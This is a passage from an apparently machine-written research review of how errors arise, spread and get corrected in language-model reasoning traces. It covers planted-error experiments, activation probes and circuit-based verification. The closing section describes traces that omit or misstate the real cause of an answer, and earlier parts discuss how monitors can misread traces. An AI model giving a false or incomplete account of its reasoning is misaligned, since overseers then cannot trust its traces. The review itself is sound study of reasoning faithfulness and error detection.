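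Stronger models also tend to get further before their first mistake. *PhysElite* (2026) tested models on olympiad physics and recorded the first step that did not earn full marks. On average, this was step 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 and around step 1.4 for weaker open models. One model with 7 billion parameters failed at the first step 96.8% of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model is weak for competition mathematics, so we expect its errors to come early. But these figures count steps from the start, so they don't show how much the model affects where the first error falls as a fraction of the trace.

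Subhnil's rollout rule doesn't fully explain the difference between studies of Qwen3-4B and the smaller model. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) sampled 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points in failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026. In the examples it presents, success rates were high at early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The model could therefore often solve these problems from early in the trace, but went wrong later. However, the results cover only a few selected traces and don't locate the first invalid step in the text.

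Researchers could test how much the definitions matter by applying both to the same failed traces. They would mark the first invalid step, then sample long rollouts from just before and just after it. If the success rate barely changed at that step and collapsed only much later, the early errors and late losses would be different events. If it collapsed at once, the failure would fall at the same step under both definitions, and the gap between the two studies would have to come from their models, problems and choice of traces.

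## How errors spread, are ignored or get corrected

The simplest model of errors in a trace assumes that every step has the same chance $p$ of being right, whatever happened before it. The chance that $t$ steps in a row are all right is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the *horizon length*, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free trace falls to some level $s$:

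$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step allows ten times as many steps. These figures come from a formula that Sinha and colleagues offer only as a guide to intuition, because it assumes that errors are independent and the model never corrects itself.

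### Error rates measured step by step

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks where a model has to keep track of an exact state, such as the order of a list while it swaps neighbouring items. The models made an error on 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of the steps that followed an error. If every step had an error rate of 3.1%, the chance of 50 clean steps would be

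$$0.969^{50} \approx 0.21$$

The 8.9% plays no part in this calculation, since no step in a clean trace follows an error.

For a trace that long, 0.21 is probably too high. The 3.1% is an average over all depths, and Guo and colleagues argue that the error rate rises as the trace gets longer. For GPT-4o, they give the error rate at depth $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d) = 0.02 + 0.001\,d$$

The error rate per step rises from 2.1% at the first step to 7% at the fiftieth, which lowers the chance of completing 50 steps without an error to about 0.10. These rates come from fitting the formula to GPT-4o's final accuracy, not from measuring errors at each depth. That accuracy fell from 87.5% on puzzles that need at most 10 moves to 6.6% on puzzles that need more than 50.

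Allowing for recovery makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a model has a 3.1% chance of making an error at each step and, once it has made one, a 5% chance per step of correcting it. Only 21% of its 50-step traces would be free of errors, but about 62% would be on a correct path at the end. Even a low rate of self-correction can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in step accuracy, at least until the trace passes its unrecoverable step.

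### Whether one mistake leads to another

Differences in problem difficulty could explain the gap between the 3.1% error rate after a correct step and the 8.9% rate after an error, even if one error doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose a quarter of traces deal with hard problems and have a 10% error rate at every step, the rest have a 1% rate, and errors are independent within each group. Steps that follow an error would then come disproportionately from hard problems. The pooled error rate would be 3.1% after a correct step and 7.9% after an error, close to the measured figures.

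To find out whether earlier mistakes cause later ones, researchers have to change the earlier steps while keeping the task the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running total. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to the total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so the measure includes new errors but not inherited ones.

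The team then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, an effect the team calls *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled a long history better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy also fell as the team added errors. This may happen because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

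Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This result doesn't establish that reasoning models are unaffected by mistakes within a trace. The history included the model's earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, and the new traces did not refer back to those answers. An error halfway through a trace is harder to ignore, because the model needs the surrounding text to continue.

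A model can also carry an old error forward without making any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. In a follow-up experiment, Serval raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model counted on correctly from the wrong number, so every later count was wrong.

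When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. It could use the true count when given it, but nothing in the ledger prompted it to recount. The test doesn't show whether a single reminder would have been enough.

### A deviation that shrinks or grows

Some researchers describe the spread of errors with a linear equation from the study of dynamical systems. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write $e_t$ for the deviation between the model's state at step $t$ and the correct one:

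$$e_{t+1} = J_t\,e_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The matrix $J_t$ describes how the step changes the existing deviation, and $\varepsilon_t$ is any new error. If $J_t$ were the number 0.9 at every step, a deviation would shrink to 12% of its size after 20 steps. If it were 1.1, the deviation would grow almost sevenfold. For the ledger count, the factor is 1, since an offset of 10 stays at 10.

This picture fits the pens problem only in part. The slip makes the total 10 too low, and subtracting the broken pens leaves the deviation at 10. Dividing by 5 reduces the deviation to 2, but the answer, 4 bags, is still wrong. With bags of 3, the recheck removes the deviation all at once. That correction comes from a decision to go back, which is hard to represent as a small deviation passing through the same sequence of steps.

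Cai and colleagues present the equation as an analytical aid and make no empirical claim for it, because a state of reasoning is not generally a differentiable vector. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, rely on it more heavily. They assume that the growth factor is typically above 1 in complex tasks, so that errors grow geometrically, and derive a maximum useful length for a chain of reasoning.

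They used the spread of the model's attention as a stand-in for the growth factor, which would take too much computation to calculate. They also measured how success varied with chain length. On olympiad-level mathematics, performance held up for chains of fewer than about 20 steps and fell below 10% for longer ones. Growing deviations would produce such a decline, but so could independent errors, and problems that need longer chains tend to be harder, so the growth factor remains an assumption.

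### Planting an error

Researchers can observe more directly how errors spread by planting one and letting the model continue. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) did this mainly with Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model that is not trained to reason at length. They used questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and kept 7,691 that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps.

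They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model carry on from there. In GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an arithmetic operation. In the other two datasets, they rewrote the step to do one of the following:

- assert a wrong answer with confidence
- rule out the right answer
- reverse a conclusion
- draw a misleading analogy
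- contradict a fact

A judge model sorted the resulting 21,238 continuations by outcome. In *silent bypass* (45.3%), the model ignores the error and still reaches the right answer. In *self-correction* (26.9%), it points out the error and recovers. In *error propagation* (27.8%), it follows the error to a wrong answer. If someone planted "3 × 14 = 32" in the pens trace, a next line of "42 − 12 = 30" would be silent bypass, "Wait, 3 × 14 is 42" would be self-correction, and "32 − 12 = 20" followed by the answer 4 would be propagation.

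| | Accuracy before planting | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors propagated more often on the datasets that were harder for the model. The comparison within MMLU is better evidence of this than the comparison between datasets, because GSM8K received different kinds of errors from the other two, while MMLU's question format and kinds of error were the same throughout. Across 29 MMLU subjects, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three datasets and propagated more errors on each. A likely reason is that a model has less information to compare the planted step with when the subject is obscure, so a confident false statement may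 be the best information it has.

Jia and Mu also planted wrong numbers in a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, where 64.5% propagated, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. The size of the change made little difference. In a regression on all their data, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. The type of error can matter more than it did in this regression. On the same arithmetic task, misleading text propagated only 18.6% of the time, so a model may follow a wrong number much more readily than a wrong claim about the answer.

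Propagation also depended on the error's position, falling from 33.5% for errors planted a quarter of the way through to 22.5% for those planted three quarters of the way through, partly because an early error has more steps left to affect.

The percentages for silent bypass and self-correction are very uncertain. When Jia and Mu gave the judge four versions of its instructions, it classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of recovered continuations as silent bypass, depending on the version. Two human annotators also read many of the supposed self-corrections as silent bypass, so the true share of bypass is probably higher than 45.3%. Propagation is easier to identify because the final answer is wrong, but the scoring sometimes marked correct answers wrong on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample from that dataset, the annotators found propagation in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the original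 labels, though the order of the three datasets stayed the same.

### Natural errors and reasoning models

A planted error is off-policy, and a model may reject it more easily than its own mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) examined natural mistakes in 601 traces with wrong answers and reports that early errors typically carried through to the end. But this sample excludes traces in which the model fixed an early error and reached the right answer.

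*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counts how many traces with at least one detected failure still end in the right answer. On some benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models, but on LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the ordinary models recovered more often. Among traces with a failure, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher for those with visible self-correction. Some of that gap may arise because errors on easier problems are easier to notice and fix.

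Reasoning models can gain accuracy by making fewer errors as well as by recovering from them more often. On two benchmarks that combine text and images, they recovered about as often as the ordinary models, but their rate of logical failures was 32% to 45%, compared with 53% to 55% for the ordinary models.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 also did well in the planted-error experiment, with errors propagating in 5.1% of its continuations on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. However, Jia and Mu planted these errors in the solution the model writes after its thinking block. The model may already have reached its answer by then, so the low rates are weak evidence about errors inside the trace.

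### When the model ignores its own text

Silent bypass is a problem for anyone who reads a trace as the computation behind the answer. Suppose the pens trace reads "3 × 14 = 32", then "42 − 12 = 30", then "30/3 = 10". The 42 doesn't come from the line above it, so the model must have multiplied again without writing it down or found the number in some other way. Anyone who assumes that each line follows from the last would misunderstand how the model reached its answer. A monitor that flags the false line would also raise a false alarm, because the answer is correct.

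The same doubt applies to traces without errors. If the model would have written "42 − 12 = 30" even after a wrong product, it may not have taken the 42 from the correct product in an error-free trace either. This is why Jia and Mu call the chain of thought on easy tasks "decorative". On hard tasks, where errors propagate more often, they call it "load-bearing" because later text depends on what the model has already written.

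The word "decorative" overstates the result. The experiment damages one step and lets the model write the rest, so it shows only that the model can do without that step, not that it can do without a trace. Llama 3.1 8B silently bypassed 79.7% of the errors planted in its GSM8K solutions, but Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas found that it solved few GSM8K problems without a trace. The trace as a whole was therefore essential, even though most of its lines seem to have been replaceable. After an error, the model still had the earlier steps and could reread the question and recalculate the missing number.

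Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model corrected an error or ignored it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes an experiment that starts a trace with an unhelpful thought and compares the model's accuracy with and without it. If the two are equal, the model has recovered, but it may have either refuted the thought or ignored it.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) varies the text around a planted error. One variant ends the reasoning immediately after the error, which leaves no room for a written correction. Another starts the final answer with "Based on my thinking above," to encourage the model to rely on the trace. If a model followed the error with that opening but answered correctly without it, the model would probably have been ignoring the trace when the opening was absent.

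### Tracing an error to its source

When errors propagate through a long trace, a *dependency graph* can help a reader find where they began. Each step is a point linked to the earlier steps it relies on, much like the premises that Mukherjee and colleagues record. Starting from a wrong answer, the reader follows the links back to a wrong step whose own premises are all correct. In the bags-of-5 trace, the reader goes back from 4 to 20 to 32 and stops at the multiplication.

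*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that does much of this automatically. It splits a trace into sentences, and a language model picks out those that make a checkable claim and identifies their premises. The tool then checks facts by searching the web and checks logic by translating each step into formulas for an automated solver. It draws red arcs from wrong steps to the later steps that depend on them.

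Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labelled. On average, it caught 80.1% of the errors in a trace, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Simply prompting GPT-5 to judge each sentence caught fewer errors (65.8%), but more of the sentences it flagged were wrong (43.2%). The team deliberately favoured catching more errors, since a user can dismiss a false alarm but may never find an error that the tool missed.

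When the tool wrongly flags a step, it also flags the steps that depend on it in the graph. These propagated labels made up 44.48% of all false alarms. In one trace, the tool rejected the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, because its web search had found a similar but different claim. That mistake led to a run of 18 flagged sentences.

A small rate of false rejections can affect much of a chain if the checker also rejects every step that depends on a rejected one. Suppose a chain has 100 correct steps, each relying on the one before, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of steps on their own merits. If these errors are independent, the checker will flag about 37% of the chain on average. The false alarms come in runs, so a user who clears the first step in a run can often dismiss the rest.

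A dependency graph shows how the steps in the written reasoning relate to each other, which may differ from how the model produced them. If the model silently bypasses an error, the graph could link a later step to a false line that the model never used. Researchers still need an intervention such as resampling to establish that one sentence affected another.

### Why an impossible number helps

In the pens problem, the model gets 32 instead of 42 for 3 × 14, as one would by forgetting to carry the 1, so its count of usable pens is 10 too low. If the correct count fills bags of 5 exactly, the wrong count does too, because 10 is a multiple of 5. But 10 isn't a multiple of 3, so when the pens should fill bags of 3 exactly, the error leaves a remainder that could prompt the model to check its earlier steps.

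A different error could be visible in both versions. If the model wrote 41 instead of 42, it would have 29 usable pens, which don't divide evenly into bags of 3 or bags of 5. A check catches an error only if the error changes what is being checked. The ledger had no such check, because a count that is 10 too high looks like any other count.

This also suggests that a constant 5% chance of repair at each step is unrealistic, and that corrections should cluster where a result conflicts with the model's knowledge. Suppose the model flags a fractional number of bags 90% of the time but a plausible whole number only 5% of the time, and fixes 80% of the problems it flags. It would then recover in 72% of traces with bags of 3 but only 4% of traces with bags of 5, although the slip and the model's skill at multiplication are the same in both.

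To repair an error, the model has to notice a conflict and find its cause. The fraction shows that something is wrong, but the fault could lie in the product, the subtraction or the reading of the question. In a short trace, the model can check all three. One trace in Chen and colleagues' user study had 97 steps and included a digit-by-digit calculation. A mistake in borrowing led to impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and each time the model went back and adjusted earlier digits. Several of these repairs succeeded, but the final answer still depended on a thousands digit that the model had forgotten to reduce.

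## Detecting and correcting errors from the model's activations

In the pens problem with bags of 5, nothing in the later text reveals the error. If the activations contained a signal of it, a monitor could use that signal to flag the error, and researchers might be able to change the signal to correct the reasoning. These two uses need separate tests, because a signal can predict errors accurately without affecting them.

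### Hidden error awareness

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that models detect their own errors internally while their text sounds confident. They had nine models solve MATH-500 problems step by step. They then trained a linear probe on 100 problems to predict from the last activation of each trace whether the final answer was wrong, and tested it on 200 others. The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

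| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, end of trace | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 |
| Probe, end of first step | 0.79 |
| Word-based classifier, first step | 0.59 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 for right traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. The team calls the combination of a strong internal signal and confident text *hidden error awareness*.

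The 0.95 is the best of the five held-out results. The other four models scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and the 0.85 came from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The first-step figure also comes from a smaller sample of 89, on which the probe scored only 0.80 at the end of the trace.

The length limit may have made wrong solutions easier to detect. Yuan and colleagues capped generation at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and a solution cut off at the limit would usually have no final answer and count as wrong. A probe on the last token could spot such a trace because it stops mid-calculation. They don't report how many traces were cut off, but a probe trained on just ten problems scored 0.92, which would make sense if many of the wrong traces were cut off.

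The comparison with text is uneven too. The word-based classifier saw only the first step, while the activation at the end of that step can also contain information about the question. A better reader could find more in the text, as one of the team's examples shows. Asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 litres a day each, the model correctly computed 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave this trace an error score of 0.93 and the model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, but the error is also visible in the text.

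### Hard problems and noticed errors

A first-step score of 0.79 is striking because the trace may not contain an error yet. The probe could instead be detecting that the problem is hard for the model. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 30% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a problem is hard will find that 87.5% of wrong traces come from hard problems, compared with 25% of right traces. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

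$$0.875 \times 0.75 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.875 \times 0.25 + 0.125 \times 0.75) \approx 0.81$$

This probe scores above 0.79 without detecting any errors. Given two attempts at the same problem, it could identify the wrong one no better than chance.

Other researchers have predicted success before the model starts reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes on activations from the prompt alone predict success better than classifiers based on the prompt's words or length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds a similar signal for programming tasks, even after controlling for prompt length. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, before most errors could have occurred.

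Yuan and colleagues did try to control for difficulty. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on problems that produced both. As Bulut points out, they did this only for the probe that reads the full trace, so the first-step result has no such control. If the probe's scores are roughly normal with equal spread, an effect size $d$ converts to an AUROC by

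$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Model | Problems with both outcomes | $d$ | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For the 3B model, the score falls from 0.95 across problems to about 0.65 when difficulty is largely held constant. Some signal specific to the individual trace probably remains, at least in three of the models, but it is far weaker than the headline score would suggest. In the distilled reasoning model, wrong traces scored slightly lower than right ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

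### Errors in single sums

The evidence of error signals is better for individual calculations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to add pairs of three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit. Both were right about 90% of the time in the later layers. If the two predictions differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake. In the pens example, this would be like reading both the wrong answer, 32, and the correct one, 42, from the activations at "3 × 14 =".

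Difficulty can't easily explain this kind of detector's success, because the detector has to find two specific digits that disagree. The probe could have learned to do the addition itself. Some evidence against this is that the operands were readable by layer 5, but the correct answer was readable only much later. The team thinks the probes refine a partial, noisy version of the correct result that the model doesn't fully use.

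On word problems that needed only addition, error detectors were right 80% to 90% of the time on a roughly balanced set of steps. Detectors trained on bare sums did nearly as well on these problems, with about 85% accuracy, because the calculation was the same. But Yuan and colleagues' probes for wrong mathematics solutions scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on multiple-choice science questions, so the probes did not detect a general sign of error.

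### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

A probe can flag an error without showing what went wrong. Zhao and colleagues, a team at Meta, tried to get closer to the cause with Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), the method behind the detector for true-or-false logic problems described earlier. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, in four stages:

1. Replace every MLP with a transcoder. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a token.
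2. Build an *attribution graph* for each step. Its points are input tokens, active features and likely next tokens, and its links show how strongly one influences another.
3. Keep the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise the graph as a list of numbers.
4. Train a classifier on those numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The links in the graph come from the transcoders' weights. Between two features at the same token, and leaving out normalisation, the direct influence of feature $i$ on feature $j$ in a later layer is

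$$A_{i \to j} = a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the first feature's activation, $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and $e_j$ is the direction that activates the second feature. If $a_i = 4$ and $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.5$, the first feature contributes 2 to the second feature's input. The algorithm starts from the likely next tokens and follows the strongest links backwards.

The summary statistics fall into three groups. Global statistics include the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Node statistics describe how strong the features are and which layers they come from. Topological statistics describe the shape of the graph, such as how densely connected it is and how short the path is from the question to the output.

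The team tested CRV on generated arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) expressions and on GSM8K. They dropped every step after the first error, so the classifier had to find steps that were themselves invalid rather than steps that were wrong only because of an earlier error.

| AUROC | CRV | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 |
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.588 |

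Even on arithmetic, the threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps also flagged 37% of the right ones. The method needs orders of magnitude more computation than a probe, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool rather than a practical monitor.

The "structural fingerprints" that the team describes depend less on the graph's shape than the phrase implies. On arithmetic, removing the topological statistics lowered the AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883. Shape may matter more for questions about retrieved documents, where *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that the graphs for right answers were deeper and drew more evenly on the evidence than those for wrong answers.

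The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.570 | 0.616 |
| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.702 | 0.458 |
| Boolean | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.759 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.706 | 0.652 |

Two of the scores are below chance, so a pattern associated with errors in one task was slightly associated with correct steps in another. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, except on Boolean expressions. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each.

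When the team built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model wrote the step being checked, the AUROC was 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K. The GSM8K score is no lower than for graphs built after the step. We would expect a graph that captures the error itself to be more informative once the error has occurred, so on GSM8K, CRV may mostly be detecting that a difficult step is coming. On arithmetic, difficulty alone is a less likely explanation, because graphs built after the step score higher and CRV kept its lead when the team compared expressions with the same number of operators.

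### The choice of baseline

CRV's lead also depends on the choice of baselines. The two activation probes among them scored only 0.53 to 0.56. They averaged activations over a whole step, which could hide a signal that appears at one token. On two of the three tasks, the best layer was the token embeddings, before the model had done any computation. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's results suggest that a small non-linear probe at the equals sign would have been a much stronger baseline on arithmetic.

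None of the baselines used the text of the reasoning steps. A larger Llama model produced the GSM8K labels by judging each written step, given the correct final answer, so a good enough reader could reproduce many of them. A short program could check most of the steps in the generated tasks. CRV shows that errors have detectable traces inside the model, but it doesn't show that those traces contain information missing from the text.

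In other studies, stronger text baselines have reduced the apparent advantage of activations. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the probe only narrowly beat a classifier based on features of the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved the accuracy of predicting correct answers by about 3 percentage points or less over the best baseline built from the prompt. Those baselines included the question's category, which was a good guide to its difficulty. The paper also points out that a model's activations must encode its decision to refuse a question, but need not encode whether an answer is true, since that depends on the world.

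To show that activations contain a sign of error that is not visible in the text, researchers would need to compare a probe with a capable language model that reads the question and the same part of the trace, using different attempts at the same problem. Arithmetic just before the result appears is the most promising case, since the text contains no wrong number yet.

### Pushing along one direction

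Yuan and colleagues also tested whether their signal could repair the reasoning. They made four attempts:

| Attempt | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the error direction | 53% before, 47% to 56% after | 60% before, 60% to 64% after |
| Pick the trace with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62%, against 75% by majority vote | 70%, against 75% by majority vote |
| Ask the model to revise its solution | 60% before, 57% after | 70% before, 67% after |
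| Blend in activations from a right trace, half and half | 65% before, 0% after | 33% before, 7% after |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can detect errors but not correct them. However, only the first and last attempts change the model's activations.

Choosing among finished traces tests how well the probe detects errors within a problem. For the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than picking a trace at random (72%), even though at least one of the 12 traces was right for 91% of problems. We would expect this from a probe that mainly detects how hard a problem is, because all 12 traces attempt the same problem. Asking for a revision tests the model's ability to fix its work. When the team asked for revisions only where the answer was wrong, accuracy rose by just one percentage point, so even a perfect detector would hardly have helped.

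The steering experiment is more direct. With $\hat{w}$ as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the team changed each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the component along the error direction, and at $\alpha = 8$ it reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. Accuracy at $\alpha = 1$ rose by two points in the 3B model and one in the 7B model.

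The patching experiment is harder to interpret. Replacing or blending whole activations also overwrites information about the current sentence, so incoherent output shows only that the two traces didn't mix. Patching whole activations can work in other settings. When Mehrafarin and Konstas patched activations from a trace into a prompt that asked for a direct answer, 17% of the patched activations led to the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

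One result in the patching table also doesn't fit the claim that every attempt failed. On problems with both right and wrong traces, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The percentages in that column would fit a sample of 15, which would make the gain two problems. A gain that small doesn't show that the method works, but it isn't evidence that it fails either.

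In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on puzzles where it must combine six numbers to reach a target, backtracking when it gets stuck. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, starting with 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end, while starting with 10 × 50 = 500 allows the model to finish by subtracting 75. A program can check exactly whether the target is still within reach, so labelling doesn't require a judge.

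By the end of a trace, linear probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The team then steered the model with the probe's direction, with the difference between average activations for right and wrong traces, and with a vector optimised to make a correct answer more likely. In tests of different sets of attention heads on 256 puzzles, the best result came from the optimised vector, which fixed five answers and broke three. When the team steered more often, more answers changed, but mostly for the worse. Steering did affect the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, so it changed the model's behaviour without improving accuracy.

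### Two corrected steps

Zhao and colleagues corrected two faulty steps, each by changing a single feature. In the first case, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly, then multiplied the 14 by 7 too early and ended at 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed a highly active last-layer feature that the team associated with multiplication. They returned to the point just before the mistake and set that feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

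The second expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model reached 41, then treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. When the team strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

The team presents only these two cases and doesn't report how many others they tried or how often the same change broke a correct step. A person also had to interpret the graph and choose the feature. The label "multiplication" would need testing too, because many feature labels failed when Ma and colleagues tried to falsify them.

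The two papers' conclusions sound contradictory, but they rest on very different experiments:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as wrong | the final answer | one step |
| What they changed | the direction that best predicts a wrong answer | a feature linked to one operation |
| When | throughout the solution | just before the faulty step |
| Evidence | average accuracy | two selected cases |

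A direction that separates wrong traces from right ones combines many kinds of failure, and much of it may reflect how hard the problem is. Removing it doesn't give the model the fact or method it lacks. In the pens trace, lowering the error score at "3 × 14 =" wouldn't make the model write 42, although strengthening whatever favours 42 might.

The multiplication feature has a much more specific effect, but it isn't an error signal. The corrected trace for the first expression multiplies one step later, so leaving the feature at zero could have broken that step. The experiment shows that the feature influences which operation the model chooses and that this choice caused the error, but not that the patterns CRV detects cause errors in general. A fair test would apply a fixed rule for choosing a feature to every flagged step, then count how many steps improve and how many get worse.

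"Diagnostic, not causal" is therefore a reasonable description of the directions that Yuan's and Nwadike's teams tested, but it doesn't apply to all internal signals related to error. For example, Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction changed how often models backtracked.

### Intervening only when needed

Any repair method must also avoid damaging correct reasoning. If a model is right 90% of the time, a method that fixes 30% of its wrong answers gains three percentage points, but breaking 3.3% of the right answers cancels the gain. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) similarly argues that a constant correction can corrupt the sound steps that come before an error. Its method steers attention heads only when it detects an error.

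Even an estimate of a problem's difficulty can help correct errors. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) found that steering selected neurons fixed some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong, so the method steers only on problems that the model seems likely to fail. It predicts failure from activations on the prompt, before the model could have made an error, with an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME.

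Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations between numbered steps. On GSM8K, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.87 late in the trace, compared with about 0.63 after the first steps. Prompting the model to write another step before every answer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Prompting it only when the classifier predicted an error raised accuracy by 0.9 points. This fixed 26 of the 90 wrong answers the classifier flagged but made 14 right answers wrong.

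The team had more success with a method that changes the activations. They averaged the activations from correct solutions at each step to get a typical path, then nudged the model's activations back towards that path whenever they strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, and at least 97% of the answers that were already right stayed right. Accuracy hardly changed on shorter problems. The percentages would fit gains of 13 problems out of 171 and 5 out of 65, so the second gain in particular is uncertain.

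Unlike a single error direction, this method's correction changes from step to step and depends on how far the model has strayed. That may be why it worked better, though the teams also used different models and problems. The method may also depend on this format. When the model solved GSM8K problems without the required step labels, the AUROC of the team's error classifier fell from 0.87 to 0.60.

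## Reasoning that never appears in the trace

When the pens model writes "3 × 14 = 42", the text doesn't show how it did the multiplication. That happened in the activations, and leaving it out doesn't make the line misleading. But if the question included a note saying that a teacher thinks the answer is 4, and the model answered 4 because of the note, the trace could have more serious flaws.

| Text in the trace | What produced it | Problem |
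|---|---|---|
| "So they fill 4 bags." | the note | omitted cause |
| "More pens are probably faulty, so 4 bags." | the note | false cause |
| "3 × 14 = 42" | a calculation inside a forward pass | unwritten computation |

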